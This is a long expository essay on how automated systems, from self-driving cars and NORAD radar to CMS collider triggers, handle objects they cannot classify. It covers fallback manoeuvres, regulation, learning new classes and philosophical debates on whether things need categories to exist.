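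Complaints to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem. Complaints had also risen around the time of a recall and press coverage, so their number partly reflects publicity.

### The case for discarding unclassified signals

Most returns that a sensitive radar cannot identify come from nothing important. The Canadian general warned that weaker filters let through more false contacts from birds and windblown dust. VanHerck said NORAD had for years sent fighters after radar tracks that they could not match to anything. Some of these were probably birds or weather. When false detections nearly always go unclassified, the lack of a classification is evidence that the object is absent, and a system that ignores this will overestimate p.

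The threshold rule also doesn't account for the resources that acting on one detection takes away from others. Suppose weaker filters add 500 contacts a day, each with a 0.2% chance of being real, and a crew can inspect only ten. With F = 1, all 500 exceed the threshold of 0.1%. But if the crew inspects ten of these, it will find 0.02 real objects on average, compared with 0.5 if it inspects ten contacts with a 5% chance each. When capacity is limited, the crew should inspect the contacts with the highest p × M and leave the rest uninspected.

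False alarms can also weaken the response to real ones, and when new inputs are rare, a person may have to check over a hundred alarms to find one that is correct. A driver who has overridden ten unnecessary slowdowns may override the eleventh when there is a sofa on the road. Uber introduced its one-second delay in braking because it feared false alarms. Suppose ten false alarms raise the chance that an operator ignores the next real one by 20 percentage points. With M at 1,000, they add an expected loss of 200, or 20 each. This raises F from 1 to 21 and the threshold from 0.1% to 2.1%.

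### The case against

Discarding unclassified detections hides the mistakes that result. Developers need to know how often these detections are real to choose a threshold, and they can't find out if the system discards them. A false alarm usually leaves a record, such as a complaint or an unnecessary stop, but a miss may leave none. NORAD learned of the four earlier balloons only because intelligence agencies had other information. The measured harm from false alarms will therefore tend to look larger than the measured harm from misses, even if misses actually do more harm.

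Whether an object gets a label also depends on what developers or officials expected to encounter. VanHerck explained that NORAD had seen no need to change its filters until the 2023 balloon drew attention to slow objects. In an opening statement at a hearing of the US Senate Armed Services Committee (2023), a speaker described military pilots' frequent encounters with unknown objects over at least eight years, and cited a former deputy defence secretary's remark that there would have been an uproar if any of the objects had carried a "made in China" label. If people respond only to what they can name, an unfamiliar danger gets less attention than a familiar one of the same size.

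A system can keep a detection without acting on it, so neither argument settles whether it should raise an alarm. Keeping detections this way addresses much of the worry about overload and lost trust, because stored data do not interrupt anyone. Because the data had been kept, NASA could recompute its flagged readings, and NORAD later reconstructed the paths of some high-altitude balloons. But storage does not help a car that is about to hit something, so the case for discarding a detection there has to depend on p, F and M.

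### Which default fits which conditions

| | Favours treating it as real | Favours treating it as absent |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | Get a name about as often as real objects do | Usually go unnamed |
| Cost of acting | Small, and easy to reverse | Large or irreversible |
| Cost of a miss | Large, and acting can still prevent it | Small, or easy to repair later |
| Number of detections | Few enough to handle | More than anyone can check |
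| Other sensors | Agree, and make different errors | Should detect it but do not |

The same system may need to treat an unclassified detection as real in some situations and as absent in others. Suppose the detection has a 2% chance of being a harmful object. With the losses used above, a car on the empty road should brake at once, because the expected loss is 0.98 for braking and 20 for driving on. With another car close behind, the expected loss is 49 for braking at once, 20 for driving on, and 7.9 for slowing down to look again. The car should then slow down and look again, or drive on if it doesn't have time to do so.

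## What should happen after a system reports an unknown?

Reporting an unknown helps only if the system or its developers respond. Uber's system in Tempe labelled the woman "other" several times, and each time it predicted that she would stay where she was. A car first has to reach a safe state, and it may then ask a person for help. Developers can also keep the data and use it to train the system to recognise a new class.

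### Fallback manoeuvres

A fallback is a planned response for when an automated car cannot continue its trip. The car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It lists reasons for ending a trip, including mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and a human driver who doesn't respond to a request to take over. It also lists leaving the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. A single unknown object doesn't have to end the trip, since the car can often slow down, scan the object again and drive around it.

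Stopping can itself be dangerous. Suppose a car stops in its lane just past a bend, where drivers behind first see it from 80 metres away. A driver travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 43.5 metres before braking, which leaves 36.5 metres. Stopping at 6 m/s² takes 70 metres (29²/(2 × 6)), so the driver hits the stopped car at about 20 m/s (45 mph).

Moving out of traffic can be worse than staying stopped. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

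The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a car can attain from the one it should attain. If the driving system cannot change lanes, the best it can do is stop in its lane, even beside an empty shoulder. The car should still reach the shoulder, because the road and the rest of the vehicle allow it. A manufacturer that measured its system only against what the system can do would miss this shortcoming. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of such conditions, so that a car can choose one that suits the functions it still has.

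### What the standards require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance, even if nothing has broken. It divides driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers should make known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard guides this process but does not prescribe what a car should do about an object it can't identify. A revision, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was still a working draft in July 2026.

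The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two parallel texts, a global technical regulation, has legal force in a country only if that country adopts it into its own law. The law firm Sidley, in its summary of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers it almost certain that the United States will not do so.

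The second text, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for approvals that participating countries recognise. Its adoption is not yet final, although AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes it as already adopted. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to the underlying agreement on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

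According to Sidley, the draft global regulation requires a system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. This duty depends on an object's relevance, so it covers a sofa on the road even if the system has no class for sofas. The draft sets no numerical standard for detection. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

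Experts still disagreed about categories during drafting. An expert from Sentient Futures, an advocacy organisation, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* reports that some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group left the question for July. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

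Under the UN texts, a car that cannot continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how. The car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

In April 2026, the engineering association SAE pointed out in *ADS* (2026) that the rules required manufacturers to report a car's failure to reach this state, but not a stop in an unsafe place. Regulators would then have little evidence about the danger in the example of the bend. The drafters amended the fallback requirements in June, so the objection may not fully apply to the final text.

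China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, requires a car to be able to change lanes on its way to a minimal risk condition if the person who is supposed to take over does not, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

### Remote assistance

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so operators employ people who help from a distance. When a Waymo car's software can't confidently determine how to proceed, it can send a request with live camera images to an assistant. The assistant answers a question, such as whether the road ahead is closed, or suggests a path. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. In remote driving, by contrast, a person operates the car over a network, so any connection delay affects the steering.

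Assistance is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 150 metres in that time. The car must therefore be able to slow down or stop safely by itself, and the assistant can then help it continue.

Many cars may also need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant. Waymo later said that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that waiting cars added to the congestion. Suppose 40 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, and so answer 80 a minute between them. If cars send 200 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 120 every minute. The average request rate does not reveal this problem, because one event can put the whole fleet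 in the same unfamiliar situation at once.

### Learning from a mentor without irreversible mistakes

Many learning algorithms try every action and learn from the results, which assumes that they can recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case where this assumption fails. An agent chooses between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot undo its choice, and it has no way to tell on its own which action is which, but a mentor who knows could tell it.

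In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, an algorithm with access to a mentor either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning an irreparable mistake. They also proved that an algorithm can avoid both if the mentor's way of acting is learnable in a setting without catastrophes.

The 2025 version of the method works as follows:

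1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that situation differs from the present one by more than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks some questions at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

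The method guarantees that as the number of steps T grows, the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help. A longer run offers more chances to go wrong, but the method sets a smaller ε for longer runs, which makes the agent more cautious. Plaut and colleagues then extend the result to reward, showing that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's even though nobody resets the agent to its starting point.

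The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The mentor answers before the agent has to act.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a family of rules with a finite VC dimension, and the situations that arise are not too concentrated. If an adversary can choose any situation, the family must meet a stricter condition.
- Advice carries over to similar situations. If s and s′ are two situations, using the mentor's action for s′ in s changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × ‖s − s′‖, where L is a constant.
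- The agent can measure how far a situation is from the earlier ones in which it asked.

For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, using one spot's advice for the other changes the risk by at most 0.01.

How often the agent needs help depends mainly on n, the number of values that describe a situation. The proven upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks for help is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table sets the other constants in the limit to 1, so it shows how the limit changes, not how often a real system would ask.

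| Values describing a situation (n) | A million steps | A billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

With ten values, bringing the limit down to 3.2% would take about 10³³ steps. A car's cameras and lidar produce far more than ten values, so the theorem is of little help in estimating practical workloads unless the system can describe situations very compactly. The limit on additional risk shrinks at a similar rate, slowed further by a logarithm.

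The assumption that the agent can measure distance is also demanding. Plaut and colleagues need only the distance to the nearest earlier situation, but they admit that detecting unfamiliar situations is "far from trivial". For example, an agent that relied on the three-class network's features would treat the dog as familiar and not ask. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be careless.

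### Collider triggers

People can examine an unknown later only if the system has kept the data, and at a particle collider most of the data disappear within microseconds. At the Large Hadron Collider, at the European laboratory CERN, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second inside CMS, one of the main detectors. CMS cannot store that much data, so its first filter, the level-1 trigger, passes on roughly 100,000 of these events a second, or one in 400, and software then discards most of those. As *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) points out, an event rejected at this stage can never be recovered. If the trigger selects only patterns that physicists expect, no later analysis can find a particle that leaves a different pattern.

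CMS therefore added two triggers that select events for being unusual. AXOL1TL works with reconstructed objects such as muons and jets, which are sprays of particles. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. The network learns from ordinary collisions recorded without any selection, so it rebuilds common patterns well and rare ones badly. Earlier versions of AXOL1TL computed the score from the compressed numbers. The fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses the squared error of the reconstruction, according to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026):

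anomaly score = (x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on describe the event, and x′₁, x′₂ and so on are the rebuilt values. Suppose an ordinary event (2, 1, 0) is rebuilt as (1.8, 1.1, 0.1). Its score is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. If an unusual event (2, 1, 6) is rebuilt as (1.9, 1.2, 2), its score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 16 = 16.05, and the trigger keeps it.

The other trigger, CICADA, analyzes energy deposits before software groups them into objects, so it can respond to patterns that the grouping would hide. An autoencoder would be too large for the trigger's hardware, so CMS trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's score.

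In 2024, CMS ran AXOL1TL at five thresholds with stable rates. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that most of the events AXOL1TL selected differed from those the regular triggers selected. Among events with two muons, the Z boson stood out clearly, more strongly than the J/ψ particle, which is more common and less energetic. This shows that the trigger favours rare, energetic events without anyone specifying them, although the Z boson is not new physics. ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC, deployed its first trigger of this kind, GELATO, for 2026, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026).

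Anomaly triggers can still miss a new particle whose events look ordinary. Physicists can partly check for this by recording some events without selection, and other systems can do the same. In the earlier example of a million inputs, the detector accepted 949,650, including 600 new ones. If the developer stores a random 1% of the accepted inputs and has people check them, they will find about six new ones. Multiplying by 100 gives a rough estimate of how many new inputs the detector misses. Stored alarms cannot provide this estimate because they don't include the inputs the detector accepted.

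### Grouping unknowns into new classes

A store of rejected inputs may contain dogs, buses, pages of text and odd-looking cats, so developers must sort it before they can use it to teach the system. Category discovery groups unlabelled inputs using labelled examples of known classes. The survey *Category Discovery* (2025) distinguishes novel category discovery, where all the unlabelled inputs belong to new classes, from generalized category discovery, where some belong to known ones. The generalized task fits a store of rejected inputs better, because detectors also reject some inputs from known classes.

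*Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) introduced this task and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, among other data. The researchers treated 100 species as known and gave the program labels for half of their pictures. The program had to sort the remaining half, mixed with all the pictures of the other 100 species.

It first trained a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, and to labelled pictures of the same species. It then placed a centre for each species among the features. It always assigned labelled pictures to their own species' centre, and assigned each unlabelled picture to the nearest centre. It moved each centre to the average of its pictures' features and repeated the process until the assignments settled.

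The new groups have no names, so the researchers matched groups to species in whatever way gave the highest accuracy. The program placed 56.6% of the unlabelled pictures of known species correctly and 48.7% of those of new species. On 100 ImageNet classes that differ more from one another, half of them known, the figures were 89.8% and 66.3%. Grouping therefore works much better for broad differences than for fine ones, though about a third of the pictures of new ImageNet classes still ended up in the wrong group.

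In these tests the program was told how many classes there were. When it had to estimate the number of bird species, it came up with 231 instead of 200. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) still describes a known number of classes as the common assumption. It also points out that the numbers given to new groups can be swapped without changing their meaning, but outputs for known classes have fixed meanings. If a test allowed every output to be renamed, a system that called all cats trucks and all trucks cats could get full marks.

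There may be no single correct number of groups. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) argues that research on category discovery has left "category" undefined. The same pictures could form one group of dogs or twenty groups by breed, and their features alone do not determine which grouping a user needs.

### Labelling and retraining

Someone should check examples from each group before it becomes a class. If 20% of a group of "dogs" are really foxes, a person who checks five pictures at random has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of seeing only dogs and missing the mixture. Checking 14 reduces that chance to 4%.

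It would be worse to turn the whole store of rejected inputs into a single class, because sofas, plastic bags and deer may have nothing in common except that the system rejected them. Uber's "other" label covered such a mixture. A program can also make the opposite mistake and split one class in two, for example by separating dogs photographed at night from dogs photographed by day. The change in lighting is a covariate shift, and the program should give both groups the same label.

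Active learning reduces the labelling work by choosing the inputs whose labels should help most. Many methods choose the inputs the network is least certain about, which often belong to unknown classes. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, consider labelling such inputs a waste when the developer only wants to improve the known classes. Their method first removes inputs with high energy, the logit-based novelty score described earlier. It then ranks the rest by uncertainty and energy, and sends the highest-ranked to people for labels. The process repeats as new labels arrive. A developer who wants to add classes could instead send people the high-energy inputs that this method removes.

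Retraining only on the new class would make the network worse at recognising the old ones. If every new picture shows a dog, the network can reduce its loss by raising the dog logit for all inputs, and there are no cat pictures to penalise it for calling a cat a dog. A common remedy is to store examples of the old classes and mix them into the training. ORE, the open-world detector described earlier, keeps a small balanced set of examples from all classes for this purpose. An unbalanced set with 20 pictures each of cats, airplanes and trucks and 500 of dogs would be 89% dogs, so the network would still learn to favour that label.

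Retraining also makes the old novelty threshold unreliable, because dogs now count as known and the features of every other class may have shifted. The developer therefore has to choose the threshold again, using fresh examples of all four classes. The developer also has to test the new network on objects that are still unknown, such as foxes, because learning to separate dogs from cats may have made it better or worse at rejecting them.

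## Does a thing need a category in order to exist?

The right way to group pictures of dogs depends on what the user needs. Some philosophers go further and argue that what objects there are depends on how people choose to divide the world. But someone who says that a thing needs a category may mean any of three claims:

- Things exist only under a category.
- We can single things out, in thought or by pointing, only under a category.
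- Institutions count only what they can categorise.

We can accept one of these claims without the others. A town that registers only cats has no record of any dog, but the dogs exist and their owners can point to them.

Philosophers have never agreed on a list of the most general categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Categories* (2004), Aristotle listed ten, such as substance, quantity and place, and regarded them as kinds of things in the world. Kant derived twelve from the forms of human judgment and held that they apply to everything people can know, but not to things as they are in themselves. More recently, Reinhardt Grossmann proposed eight and E. J. Lowe four. This variety is a reason to doubt that any one list is the only correct one, but not to doubt that dogs exist, since a dog is a substance on Aristotle's list and an object on Lowe's.

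### Counting objects in a small world

In the 1980s, Hilary Putnam argued that the number of objects in the world depends on a choice of concepts, a view he called conceptual relativity. He imagined a tiny world with three individuals, a, b and c. Someone who counts only individuals finds three objects. But some Polish logicians held that any two things make up a further thing, their sum. On their way of counting, the same world contains seven objects:

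a, b, c, a + b, a + c, b + c, a + b + c

There are 2ⁿ − 1 objects for n individuals (1,023 for ten), because each individual is either in a combination or not, and the empty combination does not count.

Putnam held that it makes no sense to ask which number is right until someone has chosen how to use the word "object". After that, the answer is a matter of fact, and someone who counts sums must say seven. Realists often reply that there is a single world, which people can cut up in different ways, like dough with a cookie cutter. Putnam asked what the parts of the dough are. A realist who lists all seven has already adopted the Polish logicians' way of counting.

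The two descriptions can also be converted into each other. Suppose a and c are red and b is black. If sums count as objects, "some object is partly red and partly black" is true, because a + b fits it. If they do not, that statement is false, but "one object is red and another is black" expresses the same fact. In *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*, Marvan (2016) explains that Putnam accepted two descriptions as alternatives only if they could be converted into each other in this way, described the same facts, and predicted and explained equally well.

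Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, objects that Putnam confused languages with theories, and argues that "language does not create existence." Adopting a language with a word for "part" and a sign for sums is not enough to get seven objects, because someone could use that language and deny that there are any sums. Even the name "a + b" would not guarantee a new object, because it might refer to a. The additional objects come from the postulate that any two things have a sum, which people can accept or reject in the same language.

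Putnam could reply that the line between languages and theories is blurred, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued. Raatikainen answers that the line is clear for the formal languages in Putnam's example. The objection shows that choosing words does not change how many things there are, but it does not show whether the postulate is true. Putnam could still hold that nothing in the small world determines whether it is.

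Other critics doubt that sums are objects at all. Marvan describes Peter van Inwagen's complaint that declaring by convention that sums exist is no better than declaring that a golden mountain exists. Barry Smith objected that scientific laws do not apply to a sum such as his nose and the Eiffel Tower the way they apply to ordinary objects.

Marvan considers an example from physics stronger than the one about sums. Fermions, such as quarks, make up matter, while bosons, such as photons, carry forces. In certain models, physicists can restate a theory about fermions as one about bosons that makes the same predictions. Neither description simply adds objects to the other, so the objections to sums do not apply. Putnam concluded that fermions and bosons in these cases are part of the description, and that the reality being described does not depend on the description. Marvan finds it harder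 to show that both descriptions concern the same reality, since a conversion between two theories may be purely formal.

Putnam later gave up the idea that minds make the world. He wrote that there would still have been thousands of species of ants even if nobody had invented the word "ant", or if there had never been any people. Marvan concludes that we "do not choose what exists", only how to describe it.

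Unlabelled objects still exist even if Putnam's argument succeeds. Both ways of counting include a, b and c, and differ only in whether they count combinations as further objects. The list "cat, airplane, truck" also fails Putnam's own test for an alternative description, because nobody can convert "there is a dog on the road" into statements about cats, airplanes and trucks without losing information. A description that uses only those three classes is therefore less complete than one that includes dogs.

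### Sortals

The claim about singling things out concerns sortals, which are concepts such as "dog" or "chair" that determine what counts as one such thing and as the same one later. "Water" is not a sortal, because we measure water rather than counting it as we count dogs.

Philosophers give sortals different roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke introduced the term in 1690 and Peter Strawson revived it in 1959. Strawson emphasised that sortals provide a way to count things, and Peter Geach that they provide a way to determine when two things are identical. For David Wiggins, a sortal specifies what a thing is.

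Suppose someone points at a parked car and asks how many things are there. There is one car, but it has four wheels and thousands of smaller parts, so the question has no definite answer until we know what to count. The same problem arises over time. If a carpenter gradually replaces every plank of a ship, the result may be the same ship but not the same wood. Geach concluded that "the same" is incomplete without a sortal, a noun such as "car" or "ship" that specifies the kind of thing we mean, and that something can be the same under one sortal but not under another. Wiggins agreed that we need a sortal to trace a thing through time, but denied that the answers can conflict. There is no conflict if the ship and the wood are two different things, because one can then survive when the other does not.

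An object can change sortal and remain the same object. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Wiggins called "kitten" a phase sortal because a kitten does not cease to exist when it grows up, and he called "cat" a substance sortal. When Uber's system changed a label from "vehicle" to "bicycle", it was revising an earlier guess, which gave it no reason to treat the object as new.

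Wiggins thought that things such as horses and stars existed before anyone had a concept of them, and that people need the concepts only to single them out. His claim about singling out is therefore compatible with realism.

Michael Dummett held that even pointing and saying "that" does not single out an object unless a concept settles what counts as the same object again. Someone who points at a car might mean the car, its door or its colour. According to *Categories*, Dummett also thought that "thing", "entity" and "object" are too general to be sortals.

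### "Is there a thing there?"

Amie Thomasson makes a similar point about existence. To find out whether there is a sofa on the road, we need to know when the word "sofa" applies. In *Answerable and Unanswerable Questions* (2009), she argues that some philosophers use "thing" and "object" without any conditions for when the words apply, so there is no way to determine whether their claims are true. She holds that every claim that something exists at least tacitly presupposes a category.

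The argument depends on sortals having application conditions. Symonds (2023), in *Thomasson's defence of easy arguments*, argues that Thomasson's defence of this premise fails and that it faces a serious objection.

Even if Thomasson is right, an unanswerable question does not have the answer "no". If "thing" has no conditions, nothing settles whether "there is a thing ahead" or "there is no thing ahead" is true. An engineer can avoid the problem by supplying conditions, for example by defining a "thing" as a solid surface that returns lidar pulses from the same place in two successive scans. The question then has an answer, even though nobody has decided whether the surface belongs to a sofa.

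### Attention before identification

A common objection to the sortal view is that attention can pick out an object before we know what it is. A walker at dusk watches a dark shape by the path, wondering what it is. She decides it is a bush, but it turns out to be a man. If she could single it out only as a bush, she would have singled out nothing, because there was no bush. Yet she was clearly mistaken about the man, so she must have singled him out. The philosopher John Campbell has argued that attending to a thing does not require knowing its kind. The experiments on object files and infants described earlier also support this view.

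A defender of sortals can reply that the walker must have used a more general concept, such as "solid body". Otherwise nothing would determine whether she was attending to the man, his coat or the side of him she could see.

In 1997, Fei Xu, whose infant experiments are described earlier, proposed that "physical object" is itself a sortal, which applies to anything bounded, coherent and three-dimensional that moves as a whole. We can count with this sortal. A car and its door handle are one object while they move together, and two if the handle falls off. We can also use it to trace an object over time by following its continuous path. According to *Categories*, Susan Carey, Xu's co-author on the earlier experiments, likewise concludes from studies of infants and primates that "object" is an innate sortal concept.

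This seems to contradict Dummett, but he used "object" for anything a proper name can stand for, which can include numbers. Numbers have no boundaries in space and do not move, so Xu's concept does not cover them. Dummett and Xu may therefore both be right about their own concepts.

Wiggins rejected Xu's proposal. One difficulty is that her concept does not tell us when things of a particular kind stop existing. If a machine crushes a car into a cube, a bounded object remains throughout, but at some point there is no longer a car. We need the concept "car" to say when that happened. A vehicle does not need that concept to avoid the cube, so Xu's concept may be enough for avoiding collisions even if Wiggins is right that it cannot tell us what a thing is.

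Xu's concept also leaves out some hazards. A flooded lane has no definite boundary that moves as a whole, and a pothole is a gap in a surface. Strawson pointed out that we can report such things without singling out an object, as in "it is raining" or "there is water here". Similarly, an occupancy grid does not determine how many objects there are or where one ends and the next begins. A system can therefore detect that something is present without a sortal. It needs one, or at least a general concept like Xu's, when it has to count objects or follow one of them.

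### Why "everything else" is a poor class

A developer might add a class called "everything else" to cover whatever the known classes leave out. Harnad gives a reason to expect trouble with this in *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?*, where he argues that we learn a category by contrasting its members with particular things we might mistake for them.

Harnad's main example is picking mushrooms. To recognise edible ones, a person has to learn how they differ from the poisonous ones that grow nearby, but not how they differ from chairs, planets and ideas. A search for features that distinguish them from everything else might never end. The features that work also depend on the place. Harnad worried about eating with Russian immigrants in Princeton who picked their own mushrooms, because the features that had kept them safe at home might not separate edible from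 poisonous species in America.

The same problem affects machines. Harnad imagines a program that sorts simple pictures into animals and trees. It draws a line across the lower part of each picture and labels the figure an animal if the line crosses it at least twice, since most animals have several legs and a tree has one trunk. This works until a picture shows a tree with a forked trunk or a stork standing on one leg. The program had learned a rule that worked for the pictures in its sample but doesn't hold for animals and trees in general.

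"Everything else" has no definite contents of this kind, which helps explain the limits of the "unknown" class described earlier. Rejecting an input because it resembles no known class is still consistent with the argument, since rejected inputs need not resemble one another.

Harnad also considers a category that excludes nothing. He invents the word "laylek" and points to one example after another, including people, objects, events and ideas. Everything is a laylek, so a learner could never see an example of something that isn't one. He argues that "things that exist" has the same problem, because nobody can collect examples of things that do not exist.

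A detector can learn to tell whether something is present in a place, because its sensor can also encounter empty places. It could not learn to detect existence in the same way, because it never encounters nonexistent things. Harnad's account therefore explains why "existence" would be a poor class for a learning program. It does not show that the word is meaningless, since Harnad presents it as a theory of sorting and labelling, not of meaning.

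### Brian Cantwell Smith on answering to the world

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith asked what must be true of a system for it to take an object to be an object. His friend Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, explains his answer with passages from his books in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026). Smith used "register" to mean making sense of the world by conceptualising and categorising it. He thought that dividing the world into separate objects is an achievement of intelligence, and that AI researchers should not take it for granted.

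Smith's view resembles Putnam's early view in denying that the world comes already divided into objects. But Smith also thought that the world is far more detailed than any way of registering it, and that a system must answer to the world rather than to its own representations. It must be "committed to the world as world". A system fails this test if it assumes that everything that exists fits one of its labels.

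Mitchell illustrates this with a children's story taken from a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and others. The Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for carrots and one for things found on a wall. After seeing them all, he comes to a door marked "Everything Else", opens it and finds himself outside.

Smith required that a system be able to correct its mistakes and that the difference between right and wrong matter to it. He distinguished "reckoning", the calculation at which AI already excels, from "judgment", which the University of Toronto summarises as dispassionate thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He wrote in 2019 that no existing approach to AI had begun to address judgment, and Mitchell thinks this is still true.

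Whether a machine needs to care in this sense is debatable. A car can be designed so that its measurements overrule its labels, even if nothing matters to it. This would only partly meet Smith's requirement that a system answer to the world, but it would prevent one of the errors in the Tempe crash. Caring might matter more when nobody has specified in advance which conflicts the system should look for.

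### Things that institutions bring into existence

Some things need a category in order to exist. Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that a president's status comes from recognition by the country's governing institution. No physical property makes someone president. Borders, driving licences and the playing field of a football game are similar. Without institutional recognition, none of these statuses would exist.

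These statuses still depend on things that exist without recognition. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle argues that institutional facts rest on physical ones. Money, for example, can take many forms, but it must exist physically in some form. A refugee without recognised citizenship lacks a legal status but still has a body and needs food. An institution that confuses legal status with physical existence may treat people without the status as though they were not there.

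### Residual categories

Most classifications include a place for whatever does not fit, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) examines these residual categories in systems such as the international list of diseases and causes of death. A doctor who does not know the cause of a death can use one to say so, instead of having to enter a guess that later looks like data. But a doctor in a hurry can also choose "other" to avoid finding the right code.

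Missing categories harm the people a list leaves out, who have little else in common. Suppose a health service assigns 1,000 of 50,000 deaths to "other", and 300 of these came from the same unlisted disease. Its annual figures do not show that disease, although a listed disease with 100 deaths has its own row. Officials who distribute research money according to these figures have no reason to give the unlisted disease any.

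Forcing everyone into a named category can be worse. Bowker and Star also studied South Africa under apartheid, where officials had to assign each person a race and sometimes put members of one family in different groups. The assignment determined where people could live and whom they could marry. Bowker and Star argue that every classification makes some points of view visible and hides others, so choosing a classification means choosing which ones to show or hide and who bears the consequences.

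### A face and two body types

As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The software had a category for faces, but it had learned the category's boundary poorly, like a mushroom picker who has seen only some of the edible species. It also made the opposite mistake by accepting a plastic mask as a face. Her experience alone does not show how often such errors happen.

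Whereas Buolamwini's software failed to detect a real face, body scanners at US airports detected people but treated unexpected body shapes as threats. Before each scan, an officer pressed a button for "male" or "female", and the software marked any difference from the expected body shape for that setting as a possible hidden object. The design researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is trans and nonbinary, has described setting off the alarm under either setting, which leads to a search by hand.

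Average figures can hide this kind of harm. Suppose 500 of 100,000 passengers fit neither of a scanner's settings, and the scanner raises false alarms for 60% of them and 5% of the others. That makes 300 false alarms in the first group and 4,975 in the second. The overall rate is 5.3%, only slightly above 5%, although passengers who fit neither setting are twelve times as likely to face a search.

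### The case for few categories

Sometimes the remedy is to remove a distinction rather than add a category. In 2022, the US Transportation Security Administration announced that it would replace its scanner software with a version that does not need a male or female setting. This can work because the scanner's task is to find hidden objects, not to determine anyone's sex.

A short list of categories has other advantages:

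- Each category gets more examples. If developers can afford 12,000 labelled pictures, three classes get 4,000 each and a thousand classes get 12.
- People apply it more consistently. Harnad cites George Miller's finding that people can reliably divide most sensory scales, such as shades of grey, into only about seven categories.
- Figures are easier to compare between places and years, because the definitions change less often.
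- People in small groups are harder to identify. A table that divides a village by age, job and religion may have a cell with one person in it.

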